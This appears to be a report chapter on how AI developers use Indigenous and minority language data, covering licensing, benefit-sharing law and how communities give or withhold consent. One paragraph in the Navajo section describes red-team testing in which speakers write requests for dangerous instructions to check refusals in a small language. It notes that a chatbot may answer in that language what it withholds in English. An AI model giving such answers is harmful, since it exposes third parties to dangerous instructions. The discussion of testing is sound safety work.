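For the Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, the question is about text. Language technologists at the Arctic University of Norway have built spelling checkers and other Sámi tools, largely from dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules. They have also collected Sámi texts and made some of the collections open to everyone. Linda Wiechetek and colleagues, who work on these tools, objected in 2024 to how developers take Indigenous text from the web to train large language models.

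One complaint is that developers ignore the rights of the people who wrote the texts. The others are about quality. Sámi text online does not always follow current spelling and grammar, and some of it is machine-generated. Developers who cannot read Sámi will not notice errors in a model's training data or output. These errors matter more than in English because there is so little Sámi text to outweigh them.

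Keeping Sámi text out of these models also has a drawback for speakers who want help from a chatbot, because they will get worse Sámi or switch to Norwegian, Swedish or Finnish. Sámi authors and institutions might well agree to one developer's request and refuse another's, for instance if the first let Sámi linguists correct the output. They can't make that choice if their texts are in an openly licensed collection.

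### The Mozilla Data Collective

The Mozilla Data Collective tries to give providers this kind of choice. *Vavanagi* cites it as a platform that treats contributors as stewards who govern how others license and use their data. Tarkowski says it aims to let people share AI datasets while keeping control and ownership, and that it deliberately adds extra steps between the user and the data. The platform hosts the Dholuo dataset.

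Requiring people to request access or accept terms is useful because a provider cannot know from a licence alone who has the data. Someone who downloads a file from an open website may leave no name, but the provider can later ask someone who requested access what they did with the data. This makes it easier to collect any benefit owed. But a platform cannot control a copy after download, and it gives control to whoever uploads the dataset. If a university uploads recordings without consulting the speakers, the platform enforces the university's choices, not theirs.

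### When users do not need permission

A licence can only restrict uses that the underlying right covers. Copyright can protect a recording or a translation, but it does not protect the words, sounds or grammar of a language. Creative Commons licences, for example, do not apply to uses that the law already allows without permission. If a court decides that training a model is such a use, a company can ignore both a ban on commercial use and a request for credit.

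A community may also lack the right to license recordings of its own speakers. *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data* points out that whoever makes a recording owns the copyright in it. A researcher who records an elder can therefore license the recording, and the elder may have no legal say. Even under a stewardship licence, the speakers gain control only if the researcher transfers the rights to them or signs an agreement that gives them a say.

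Many recordings are too old for such an agreement. Kukutai describes the wax cylinders, now in the Library of Congress, on which the Passamaquoddy, an Indigenous people of northeastern North America, were recorded in 1890. The Passamaquoddy have attached Traditional Knowledge labels, which are digital tags that state a community's conditions for access and use. The labels have no legal force, but librarians and researchers who want to behave well can use them to learn what the community expects.

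Te Hiku relies less on copyright because users of its API sign a contract and never receive the underlying recordings. A contract can forbid a use that copyright law permits, but it binds only the people who signed it, so Te Hiku would have a weaker claim against a stranger who obtained a leaked copy.

### Scrapers and trained models

To enforce a licence, a community must find out that someone used the data, prove it, show that it holds the relevant right, and pay for a case, often in another country. Okorie and Omino admit that once a dataset is public, its providers may not even be able to trace people who break the terms. They propose that governments set standards for how AI developers use other people's data.

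Some companies might not pay for a licence if the expected penalty for ignoring it is lower than the fee. Suppose a licence costs $50,000, and a company that ignores it has a 5 per cent chance of being caught and fined $200,000. The expected penalty is $10,000, so a company that cares only about money would take the data without paying. Universities and companies with a reputation to protect will often comply anyway, so the licence may collect mainly from the users who were already most likely to offer a fair return.

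Communities can still protest. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which documents Indigenous languages of North America, bans unauthorised data mining and once demanded that AI repositories delete improperly extracted data. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) reports the demand but not whether the repositories complied. Such demands work best against repositories, because the data is visible there and the host can remove it.

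Deleting a dataset does not remove what a model has learned from it, because training spreads the influence of each recording over millions of numbers in the model. Removing that influence would mean retraining the model, as with Māori in Whisper, and perhaps only the developer could do that. NOODL's 30-day rule helps when a company has merely failed to pay. If the company refuses to pay, ending its licence withdraws its permission to use the data, but the company still has a working model.

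A community can lose the benefit of its data even through models that the project itself releases. Rajab and colleagues published the models they had adapted with the isiXhosa recordings. A company could use one of these without downloading the recordings, so the conditions on the dataset would help only if they also covered the models.

### The cost to small researchers

Licence conditions that a large company's lawyers can deal with may stop a student. Licences can also conflict with one another. Van Gassen points out that CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC data cannot be published in a single dataset, because CC BY-SA requires adapted versions to carry the same terms, which allow commercial use, and CC BY-NC forbids commercial use. A ban on altered versions can even rule out tokenisation, the routine step of splitting text into small units before training.

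The datasets in this section have conflicting terms. MakerereNLP's terms allow commercial use, the isiXhosa recordings' research terms forbid it, and the Dholuo recordings' terms require users in rich countries to provide a benefit. A student could study all three, but she would need special permission from the rights holders to merge them and publish the result for others to check. She might have to ask several organisations for each language she added.

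Many researchers do not know which terms apply to them. Gordon and Madekufamba studied 249 African language-technology projects and report in *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets* (2026) that the copyright status and licensing terms of many datasets remain unclear. Okorie found at workshops that many people in the field used open licences without fully understanding them. Okorie and Omino acknowledge that every new licence adds to the confusion, and they want guides and tools that show which licences are compatible.

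Small communities would lose less if they shared a few standard stewardship licences that allow free research use and set a published price for companies. Standard terms would fit each community less closely, though. A community whose knowledge is sacred or dangerous to reveal would still need its own rules, or would have to withhold it.

Stewardship licences can also make more data available by giving projects terms under which they are willing to release it. Rajab and colleagues describe a Namibian project that collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga with English translations. Its makers did not release them because no African-centred licence existed that would benefit the people who created the data.

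## Can the law require that benefits be shared?

A law can bind a company even if it never asks for a licence. Governments have written laws for a similar problem, in which drug and cosmetics companies profited from plants and remedies that other peoples had known for generations. These access and benefit-sharing laws cover genetic resources and the knowledge that goes with them, so most speech and text used in AI falls outside them, but their record shows what a legal duty to share can achieve.

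### How the Nagoya Protocol works

The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty, recognises each country's authority over the genetic resources in its territory, meaning plants, animals, microbes and other material containing potentially useful genes. In 2010, governments added the Nagoya Protocol, which sets out how users should share the benefits they gain from these resources. It took effect in 2014. The United States has joined neither agreement.

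Suppose a French cosmetics company wants to study a plant that a people in another member country uses to treat burns. If that country regulates access, the process is as follows.

1. The company asks the national authority for permission before it collects anything. This is prior informed consent. If the company also wants to use the people's knowledge of the plant, it needs their consent or involvement too.
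2. The company and the provider negotiate mutually agreed terms, a contract that sets the benefits and the permitted uses. Benefits may be money, such as fees and royalties, or things like training, joint research and access to results.
3. The authority issues a permit, which the company can later show as proof of consent.
4. France checks that companies on its territory have followed the other country's rules. Under European Union law, users must keep records of where their material came from for 20 years after they finish using it.

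In an interview published by the advocacy organisation Cultural Survival, an expert says that Indigenous peoples can control their genetic resources and the related traditional knowledge under the Protocol, but this is true only where national law supports it. The Protocol leaves much to national law, including whether a community has the right to grant access to a plant on its land. A government that does not recognise a people's rights may therefore sign the contract itself and keep the benefits.

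### Why most AI data falls outside it

*ABS Big Data Data Sovereignty and Digitization* explains that a claim to benefits arises only from the "utilization of genetic resources". The Protocol defines this as research and development on the genetic or biochemical make-up of the material. Training a speech model on a lullaby involves no genetic material, and traditional knowledge counts only when it is associated with genetic resources. If an elder describes a medicinal plant on tape, a drug company that uses the description to find a new compound may owe something under the Protocol, but an AI company that uses the same tape to teach a model how the language sounds owes nothing under it.

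Even genetic information has largely escaped benefit-sharing requirements. According to Bot Populi's *Large Looting Models*, the Protocol governed only physical material, so the biotechnology industry began sequencing genes and storing the sequences as data. Some of those sequences were used to train Evo 2, an AI model of DNA. A company that uses a public database doesn't need the plant itself, so it may never have to ask anyone for access.

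Governments partly responded in 2024, when members of the Convention agreed on the Cali Fund, which takes contributions from companies that profit from digital sequence information. The agreement covers large companies in industries such as pharmaceuticals and cosmetics, and specifically includes AI services related to the sequences. Each company should contribute 1 per cent of its profits or 0.1 per cent of its revenue. A company with $200 million in profit and $1 billion in revenue would pay $2 million based on profit or $1 million based on revenue. At least half of the money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities. But the wording is "should", so a company can decline unless its own country makes payment compulsory.

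The Cali Fund matters for language data because it does not require tracing each product to its source. Companies pay because they use genetic sequence data, so nobody has to prove which sequence led to which drug. A speech model trained on thousands of voices poses the same tracing problem. But the fund does not require communities to consent to the use of sequences that are already public.

### The San and the hoodia plant

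The best-known benefit-sharing agreement is older than the Nagoya Protocol. The San, the first peoples of much of southern Africa, have long chewed the stems of hoodia, a succulent plant, to hold off hunger and thirst on hunting trips. South Africa's state research body, the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), isolated the substances it thought had this effect and applied for a patent in the mid-1990s. It then licensed the patent to Phytopharm, a British company, which brought in the American drug company Pfizer to develop a slimming product.

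Nobody had consulted the San about the deal. When journalists and campaigners drew attention to it in 2001, the head of Phytopharm told a British newspaper that the people who had discovered the plant had disappeared, though about 100,000 San lived in the region. The San hired a lawyer, Roger Chennells, and in March 2003 the South African San Council signed an agreement with the CSIR.

Under the agreement, the San would receive 8 per cent of the milestone payments that Phytopharm made to the CSIR during development, and 6 per cent of the CSIR's royalties once a product was on sale. These are shares of the CSIR's income, not of sales. At a hypothetical royalty rate of 5 per cent, sales of $100 million would bring the CSIR $5 million and the San $300,000, or 0.3 per cent of sales. *Indigenous Peoples, Consent and Benefit Sharing*, a 2009 book that Chennells edited with Rachel Wynberg and Doris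 Schroeder, examines the agreement in detail.

The San never received any royalties. Pfizer withdrew in 2003, and Unilever took over in 2004 but gave up in 2008 because of doubts about safety and effectiveness. In a trial published in 2011, overweight women who took hoodia extract for 15 days ate no less and lost no more weight than those on a placebo, and had more side effects. By the time Unilever left, the San had received roughly half a million rand in milestone payments, or about five rand (well under a dollar) for each San person in the region.

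The agreement had weaknesses unrelated to the product's failure, for which it cannot fairly be blamed. The CSIR already had the patent, so the San could bargain over their share but not over whether to allow the patent, and the agreement gave them no claim to co-own it. The agreement also did not cover businesses without a licence from the CSIR, which sold dried hoodia, or pills marketed as containing it, to dieters around the world. The San later negotiated a separate levy on the crop with South African hoodia growers, but demand collapsed before it brought in much money.

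After years of negotiation, and under pressure from the country's biodiversity law, South Africa's rooibos tea industry agreed in 2019 to pay an annual levy of 1.5 per cent of the price that farmers receive for the plant. The San and the Khoi, another Indigenous people, share the money. The first payment, in 2022, was 12.2 million rand, more than twenty times what the San got from the CSIR.

The two cases differ partly in luck, since people already bought rooibos in large quantities and nobody had to prove that it suppressed appetite. They also differ in design, because the hoodia payments depended on one patent holder's success with a future product, while the rooibos levy applies across an industry that already has sales. A community negotiating with an AI developer faces the same choice between a share of a product that may fail and a charge on existing business. However, the rooibos levy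 came more than a century after the trade began, and it pays nothing for the earlier years.

### The Havasupai and Arizona State University

No benefit-sharing treaty covered the dispute involving the Havasupai, whose reservation lies in and around the Grand Canyon. The United States is not a party to the Convention on Biological Diversity, and the Convention's members have agreed that it does not cover human genetic resources. The Havasupai could rely only on the terms of their consent and the ordinary courts.

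In 1990 researchers from Arizona State University began to collect blood from members of the Havasupai tribe, who were worried about high rates of diabetes. The researchers did not find the genetic link to diabetes they were looking for. They kept the samples, which they and other scientists used to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. In 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, went to a doctoral student's presentation at the university and learned that his work relied on Havasupai blood.

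The consent form said that the research would study the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". Therese Markow, the geneticist who led the work, defended the research as ethical. Read literally, the form covers schizophrenia but not migration. The migration research most directly challenged the tribe's beliefs, since the Havasupai hold that their people originated in the canyon. The tribe's complaint about schizophrenia was also reasonable, because people who had discussed diabetes with researchers had little reason to expect a study of schizophrenia. A broad phrase on a consent form can give legal cover to a use that nobody explained, as an open licence can.

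The tribe and some of its members sued. A trial court dismissed the case on procedural grounds, and an appeals court revived it in 2008. In April 2010 the university's governing board settled. It paid $700,000 to 41 members, about $17,000 each, returned the blood samples and promised other help to the tribe. The *New York Times* journalist Amy Harmon reported that the university had spent $1.7 million fighting the lawsuits.

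Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the researchers had broken the law, and the case set no binding rule. The tribe did get its blood samples back, which was possible because the university held a limited quantity in identifiable freezers. The published papers stayed in print. Few AI projects could return what they collected in the same way. A voice dataset is more like the papers, because other teams may already have copies, so a court order to return it would achieve less.

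The case also shows the limits of relying on courts. The members discovered the misuse by chance, then waited about seven years for a payment. Speakers whose recordings had gone into a commercial model would be in the same position, usually without a tribal government to support their case.

### Bringing benefit-sharing to AI

In *Preventing AI Extractivism*, Schulz and Loewen-Colón (2026) argue for "braiding", or combining, access and benefit-sharing with Indigenous data justice, which concerns Indigenous peoples' fair treatment and authority when others collect and use data about them. *AI & Society* has accepted the article after peer review.

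Combining access and benefit-sharing with Indigenous data justice is attractive because each has something the other lacks. Access and benefit-sharing comes with contracts, permits and government checks, but it covers genes and depends heavily on states to recognise a community's rights. Indigenous data justice covers language and culture and starts from the people's own authority, but like the CARE Principles, it carries no penalties on its own.

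A law that combined the two would have to settle who pays, how much, who receives it and what happens to those who refuse. The hoodia, rooibos and Cali Fund arrangements suggest only some of the answers.

Whoever earns money from the system should probably pay, not only whoever made the dataset. In the Hoodia case, the duty was tied to one patent holder and did not cover the other sellers. Charging university researchers who give their datasets away could discourage them from working on small languages. A threshold like the Cali Fund's would also exempt start-ups.

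Deciding how much developers should pay is easier than deciding how to divide the money. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in annual revenue from speech software paid 0.1 per cent, or $1 million, into a fund that divided the money by hours of audio. If Māori made up 0.2 per cent of the hours, as it did in Whisper's training data, Māori speakers would receive about $2,000 a year. An equal split among 100 languages would give them $10,000. A rule based on volume would give the least to the smallest languages, although an hour of their speech is usually harder to replace. A fund could instead give more to communities that need help to build and maintain their own tools, but somebody would have to judge the applications.

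Access and benefit-sharing rules were written for countries, Indigenous peoples and local communities. The trans people discussed earlier, whose videos went into a face dataset, have no equivalent standing, so a law modelled on the Nagoya Protocol would not entitle them to a share of the money unless it explicitly included them.

Enforcement would depend mostly on where the developer does business. A government can fine a foreign company that sells its service in the country, or make it show where its training data came from before selling there. The EU's record-keeping rule for genetic material offers a model. A small country has less power to enforce such rules, because the company may leave. The company could also stop supporting the local language, which would hurt speakers who use the service. Rules that several countries adopt together would be harder to avoid, but the United States,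 home to many of the largest AI companies, has not joined the Nagoya system and might stay out of these rules too.

A levy also has a moral drawback, because it collects money for communities whether or not they would have accepted payment, and developers can carry on either way. Simpson's objection to sharing the proceeds of a mine that a people could not refuse applies here. One answer is to treat old and new data differently. Developers cannot realistically get consent for everything they have already scraped, so a levy on that data is better than nothing, but a law could still require permission before anyone records a community or digitises its archives.

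The strongest practical objection comes from biologists. In *When the cure kills* (2018), published in *Science*, K. Divakaran Prathapan and colleagues complained that national access rules had made biodiversity harder to study, even for scientists with no commercial aim. The Nagoya Protocol requires governments to simplify access for non-commercial research, so part of the problem is how countries have applied it. Language researchers could also face delays if every recording needed a ministry's permit. Faster approval for non-commercial work would help, provided the approval lapsed when a company took over the data.

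### Law in force and law proposed

Most current efforts for Indigenous language data are recommendations or support programmes. The table separates them from binding rules.

| Measure | Legal force | What it means for speech and text |
|---|---|---|
| Nagoya Protocol (2010) | Binds member countries | Excludes them, apart from knowledge linked to genetic resources |
| Cali Fund (2024) | Voluntary unless a country requires payment | Covers genetic sequences only |
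| UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) | Not binding in itself | Recognises control over oral traditions and literatures |
| UN General Assembly resolution on AI (2024) | Not binding | Calls for respect for human rights |
| UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues (2025) | Recommendation | Calls for Indigenous inclusion in AI |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding | Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of training content; no duty to share benefits |
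| Kenya's traditional knowledge law (2016) | Binding in Kenya | Covers stories, songs and other cultural expressions |

UN DESA's *Ensuring Indigenous Peoples' rights in the age of AI* presents the General Assembly resolution and the Permanent Forum's recommendations as steps towards Indigenous data sovereignty. These texts give campaigners agreed language to quote to their governments, but a community cannot sue a developer for ignoring them. *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples* (Gio Lugo Miole and Park, September 2026) argues for a stronger governance framework that would treat Indigenous people as rights-holders with real authority over AI systems that use their data, languages and knowledge.

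UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, is working on a different part of the problem, helping communities hold and govern their own collections. It set up the New Commons Incubator for Indigenous languages and cultures with Microsoft and the GovLab, a research centre at New York University. The Living Library's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* describes a data commons as a shared arrangement through which a community decides how others use its data and makes sure benefits return to it. The GovLab (2026) reported 180 applications from Indigenous-led teams in more than 50 countries by the August deadline.

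It also announced a 90-minute working lunch with UNESCO and Microsoft in New York on 22 September 2026. The organisers planned to invite about 15 to 20 Indigenous data experts and actual or potential partners, and to ask what funding could meet the demand without weakening community control. The meeting was about support and investment, and had no power to make rules for AI companies.

The incubator offers six months of training and mentoring, after which teams present a proposal to possible funders. According to the application form for the *New Commons Incubator for Indigenous Languages and Cultures*, Indigenous experts judge the entries, and the partners promise not to collect or use data about Indigenous communities through the programme. Every applicant must have a letter of support from an institution, which could exclude informal groups like the WhatsApp group that started the Hula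 translation project. Non-Indigenous applicants must also show a community's support, though the form's upload section lists the letter as optional. The 180 applications are good evidence that communities want help, but teams that finish the programme still have to find funding.

Kenya's Protection of Traditional Knowledge and Cultural Expressions Act of 2016 comes closest to a binding rule for the material in language datasets. Kenya's 2010 constitution requires parliament to ensure that communities receive compensation or royalties for the use of their cultures and cultural heritage. Under the Act, communities can stop others from exploiting their traditional stories, songs and similar expressions without prior informed consent, and can claim a fair share of the benefits from commercial use. Unlike the Nagoya Protocol, the Act does not require a link to a plant or an animal.

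The Act would apply more readily to a company that trained a storytelling program on a community's folk tales than to one that trained a speech model on people reading the news aloud, because folk tales are inherited cultural expressions and a news report read in Dholuo is not. A community would face the same difficulties with proof and foreign enforcement as a licence holder. A disclosure rule like the EU's could help with proof, but a summary of millions of web pages may not mention the page that held the tales.

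## Who speaks for a community when its members disagree?

Kenya's law lets a community refuse the use of its stories, and the CARE Principles let an Indigenous people choose how it benefits. Both depend on someone being able to speak for the community, but its members may want different things, often for good reasons.

A vote alone does not settle what a divided community wants, because the result can depend on the voting procedure, and whoever chooses the procedure partly chooses the benefit. Suppose a team asks 100 speakers of a small language what they want in return for recordings. Forty want cash, 35 want a transcription tool and 25 want no recordings at all. If each speaker votes for one option, cash wins. But if the 25 opponents would rather have the tool than the cash, the tool beats cash by 60 to 40 in a direct vote. If a single objection can stop the project, nobody records anything.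 The team could report any of these results as what the community wants.

### Where there is a government

Indigenous nations with their own governments have the clearest authority to consent. The Navajo Nation, a US tribe with almost 400,000 enrolled citizens, has had its own research review board since 1996. According to Diné College's *Voices of the Diné Summit Spotlights Genetic Research and Indigenous Health* (2025), researchers must leave ownership of the data with the tribe, get each participant's consent and report findings to the community. *Partnership for Native American Cancer Prevention* notes that tribal leaders' authority over research covers publications and even anonymised or aggregate data.

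In April 2002 a Navajo committee halted genetic research within the Nation's jurisdiction until the Navajo Nation Council amended its research code. The committee had consulted tribal leaders, traditional healers and Navajo people with medical and scientific training. *Perspectives on Genetic Research* (Claw, Dundas and colleagues, 2021) analysed a 2018–2019 survey of 690 Navajo people about the moratorium. Sixty-three per cent had not known about it. When asked whether to lift it, 36 per cent said yes, 18 per cent said no and 46 per cent were not sure.

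Respondents with an opinion favoured lifting the ban by two to one, but the survey cannot show what the whole Nation thinks. The researchers recruited mostly at public meetings and door to door, and 76 per cent of respondents lived mainly on the Nation, compared with 47 per cent in census data. The survey does show that a legitimate government can decide for people who have never heard of the decision. Researchers still have to obey the ban. They can offer to pay for public education, but the tribe's own educators should run it because scientists who want access have an interest in the outcome.

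Better terms would not have produced agreement either. Supporters of lifting the ban were very likely to donate samples if community leaders approved the project or if it studied a local disease, but opponents were very unlikely to donate even under those conditions.

### When refusing has a medical cost

A refusal of this kind may mean that people miss out on treatment. Claw and colleagues report that Indigenous people make up less than 0.05 per cent of the people represented in genetic research worldwide, so medicine based on that research may suit them less well. One respondent had several autoimmune diseases and wondered whether they were hereditary or came from exposure to uranium, which companies once mined on Navajo land. Another saw no reason for the research and wrote, "We have our medicine and our culture."

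Outsiders also lose under the Navajo moratorium, since the research might help patients elsewhere. But no individual has to join a medical study to help strangers, and neither does a people. Navajo citizens who want to take part have a stronger complaint. The moratorium covers only research within Navajo jurisdiction, so those who live in a city can join a study there. Those on the Nation would have to travel, and a study in a city could not easily replace one among families living near the old mines.

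A government can lessen this problem by refusing some research and allowing the rest. Of the 690 respondents, 548 would allow genetic research on health and disease, but only 316 would allow research on migration, one of the uses the Havasupai objected to.

A government can also set a date for reviewing its refusal. The committee meant the moratorium to last only until the Nation had a policy. In August 2017, workshop participants were close to agreeing that the Nation should allow genetic research, according to the Navajo Times' *Tribe may be ready to allow genetic research*. But the group set up to write the policy was still meeting in March 2026, according to the Navajo Nation Council's *Proposed Agenda of the Genetics Policy Development Working Group* (2026). A review date would oblige the council to renew the ban or replace it. The ban should stay in force until the council decides,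 since researchers could otherwise gain access just by waiting.

The same conflict could arise over AI safety. Suppose a developer asks speakers of a small language to write requests for dangerous instructions, to check that its chatbot refuses them in that language. If the speakers decline, the chatbot may give answers that it would withhold in English, and those answers could harm other people. But the developer created this risk, so the developer should be responsible for managing it. It could disable the chatbot in that language, or let the community's own testers run the prompts and report only the scores.

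Disease outbreaks are different because withholding case numbers can endanger neighbours who had no part in the decision. A health department may need a few facts quickly, but that doesn't give it the right to reuse them for research. The Arizona Department of Health Services' *Indigenous Data Sovereignty Policy* (2026) provides for continued sharing of public health data while recognising each tribe's authority in its territory and among its citizens.

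### The member who wants to share

Some members of a community want to share what the group would withhold. Someone who volunteers their DNA also reveals information about relatives who never agreed to share it. *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* (Beans, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 meeting of 36 people with experience in research with Native communities. Attendees thought that individual rights should not override harm to the group. One said that Americans seem comfortable with the collective rights of corporations but not with those of tribes.

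The comparison with corporations also suggests a limit on a group's authority over its members. A shareholder may not publish the company's trade secrets, but the company cannot stop her from telling her own life story. By the same reasoning, whose consent is needed should depend on the material.

| What someone wants to share | Who should have to agree |
|---|---|
| Their life story or everyday speech | The speaker |
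| A traditional story that anyone may hear | The speaker, once the team has asked what custom requires |
| A story that only initiated adults may hear | The speaker and the story's guardians |
| A DNA sample | The donor, and also the group if the research will draw conclusions about the group |

Leaders who can restrict recordings could abuse that power by declaring embarrassing material sacred. A woman who records how an elder mistreated her is giving testimony about her own life, and no group should be able to block it. A restriction deserves more respect if it existed before anyone wanted to make the recording.

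Attendees at the workshop also disagreed about how much power tribal councils should have over members who live elsewhere. One wanted researchers to ask a council for its official position, share it with members in the cities and let them decide. Another compared collecting samples off the reservation to taking another country's data, and wanted the US National Institutes of Health to intervene when researchers lacked tribal approval, which would give the council a veto. Advice from the council is enough for everyday speech, but a veto makes sense for the last two rows of the table.

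### Organisations that are not governments

About 71 per cent of US tribal citizens live outside tribal lands, according to Beans and colleagues. *A systematic review of responsible stewardship of research and health data* points out that the councils and review boards that regulate research on tribal land do not necessarily have that power elsewhere. Locklear, Korver-Glenn and Echo-Hawk (2025) say in *Resisting the Institutional Hold* that discussions of data sovereignty often exclude people who live off reservations, and that universities are asking to keep data about them on university servers.

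Urban organisations can fill part of this gap. The Tucson Indian Center in Arizona has served Native people in the city since 1963, with health care, job training and emergency housing. Baysa, Lopez and Fred, in *Governing Our Data on Our Own Terms* (2026), write that for years nearly all the data it collected, from intake forms to satisfaction surveys, was designed to answer other people's questions. In 2023 the center and the health charity Partners In Health started a coalition to build a Native-led data system. They want it to record the community's strengths as well as its needs, and to use definitions of health that may differ from the county's. The project also aims to help urban Native people find, keep and advance in good jobs, according to the de Beaumont Foundation.

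The center can reasonably decide who uses its own records and who recruits through its programmes. It cannot consent for a tribe or for Native residents who never use its services. Partners In Health's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2024) describes an advisory council of "diverse stakeholders" but not how its members are chosen. This omission matters because the center depends on partners and funders, who might prefer members they find easy to work with.

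Researchers also have to avoid treating one Native organisation as the voice of all Native people. Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence* notes that the United States has 575 federally recognised tribes, each of which could take its own approach to AI. One cautious option is to delay recruitment. The University of Arizona's *Tribal Participant Information* says that a study is not actively recruiting Native participants while it consults tribes and sets up a board to control access to their data. This protects the tribes' authority, but in the meantime the study will have little to offer Native people who want to be included.

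### Which Māori body should guard the data?

Māori advocates widely agree that Māori should govern Māori data, but they disagree about the level at which that authority should sit. At the national level, a group of iwi (tribal) leaders signed an agreement with New Zealand's statistics agency in October 2019. Stats NZ's *Mana Ōrite Relationship Agreement* (2021) commits both sides to treat each other's views as equally valid. The leaders' group works through a trust, Te Kāhui Raraunga, whose chair, Rāhui Papa, wants Māori leadership built into the governance of AI, according to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*.

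Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, works from a strategy based on the hapū, a smaller kin group within an iwi. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports that people at Papawai Marae, a communal meeting place, are considering how to recover data about their land and water and host it on that land. Service providers can also be guardians of data. Te Tihi o Ruahine Whānau Ora Alliance's *Te Mana Whakahaere Raraunga* sets out a framework for an alliance that supports families.

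These arrangements can coexist, since a hapū can keep its recordings while a national body negotiates with ministries. They conflict when a company wants one signature for everything. A national body is the easiest to find and has the most bargaining power, but it is the furthest from the people who made the recordings. A hapū knows those people but may have no money for servers or lawyers.

Official lists can leave people out. Te Kāhui Raraunga runs a website that gives iwi access to data about their members. It covers the iwi on the official statistical classification (Te Kāhui Raraunga's *Iwi Data & Iwi Information Managers*), so a group missing from that list would not appear. Collecting data on iwi membership is also sensitive. At a 2021 online meeting of the Māori data sovereignty network, some people worried about the government and non-Māori doing this, because such data describe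 who Māori are (Te Mana Raraunga's *Iwi Affiliation Data* (2021)).

### Scattered groups and people in several groups

Trans people, disabled people and others with no common government can consent only as individuals. An organisation can advise a research team or refuse to help it, but cannot consent for people who never joined. It is most likely to miss people who keep their identity private or live far from any organisation. Ajmani and colleagues defend both a community's vocabulary and an individual's right to reject labels that don't fit. A team that lets one association define its categories may mislabel some of the community's members, even if it respects the community's vocabulary.

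A research team can consult several organisations that disagree, ask each contributor separately, and report whom it consulted. Writing "Twelve Deaf signers in two cities approved the labels" is more honest than writing "the Deaf community approved the labels".

Many people belong to several groups. Three iwi may share guardianship of the Waikato voice, for example, because its speaker has ties to all of them. If each of three groups has a veto and an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, all three will agree only about half the time. A deaf Māori woman might need approval from so many bodies that no project could include her. A group should therefore have a veto only over material its members hold in common, and she should be free to share her own signing.

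### What studies of community review boards found

Universities often rely on a community board to review or advise on research. Ordinary ethics committees concentrate on individuals. In *An HIV Prevention Protocol Reviewed at 15 National Sites*, Deeds, Castillo and colleagues (2008) counted 82 concerns that committees raised about a community-based HIV study, of which only 17 per cent were about the community.

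Community boards can change what researchers must offer. The board of a research centre at Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta required projects to increase the community's capacity to benefit from research, according to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*. Another of its rules barred projects that violated community values. When a member asked which values those were, the board spent six months writing them down. *A Community Coalition Board Creates a Set of Values for Community-based Research* describes how the lead researcher, an academic, redrafted the text after each monthly meeting.

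Boards may not resemble the people they speak for. For *No research about us, without us* (2026), Carmack, Kelly and colleagues interviewed seven of the ten members of a University of Houston board. All seven were women with 10 to 30 years' experience in community advocacy, and many were directors or other leaders in their organisations. Their complaints about researchers were much like those of the Quebec organisations that Godrie studied. Professionals can read a study plan and are harder to mislead. But a health director who sits on the board might want different returns from a study than an unemployed patient who doesn't.

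The way boards recruit makes this worse. Carmack and colleagues cite a survey of 44 federally funded US programmes in which 86 per cent recruited board members mainly through referrals from existing members. People tend to recommend others they know and get on with, so new members may share the old ones' views. The Houston board has two-year terms, but rotation does little to bring in different views if departing members choose their successors.

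There is little evidence on whether boards protect anyone. A review of 25 studies, which Carmack and colleagues also summarise, found that universities had set up most of the boards, some members had conflicts of interest, and few boards reported any evaluation. Researchers who gave feedback were satisfied, but the boards are not meant to protect researchers.

### Protecting people who disagree

Members may hide their disagreement when leaders control jobs or housing, or when everyone knows each other. Six of the seven Houston members spoke in one group session, and the board later agreed unanimously with the researchers' themes. The agreement may have been real, but private interviews would have tested it better. In a small community, a team can use secret ballots and should never tell leaders which members declined to take part.

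An elected board answers to more people than one chosen by referral, but a majority can still outvote the same minority every time. Reserving seats for people likely to be outvoted, such as young speakers or those who have moved away, would help. Choosing some members by lot would also help, since leaders cannot hand-pick them.

Dissenters can also put their views on record. When some hapū members in northern New Zealand disputed who had a mandate to represent them, the government released a submission calling for a pause and an independent review of consent, in Te Tari Whakatau's *Whangaroa Papa Hapu draft mandate strategy submissions and analysis part 2*. That dispute was not about data, but a dataset's documentation could similarly record how many people objected and why, without naming them. A company might use such a record to find the one member willing to sell what the others want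 to protect. The team should state that a minority's willingness to share does not permit the use of restricted material.

Individuals as well as groups must be able to refuse. If leaders agree to a project, each member must still be free to decline without losing services or a share of any common benefit. If the guardians of restricted knowledge refuse, the team should not seek approval from someone else.

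When a community cannot agree, waiting is usually safer than releasing the data, because a release cannot be undone. Waiting is much riskier when the last fluent speakers are old. In that case, the team can record those who are willing, leave the recordings with someone the community trusts, and keep them closed until its members decide.
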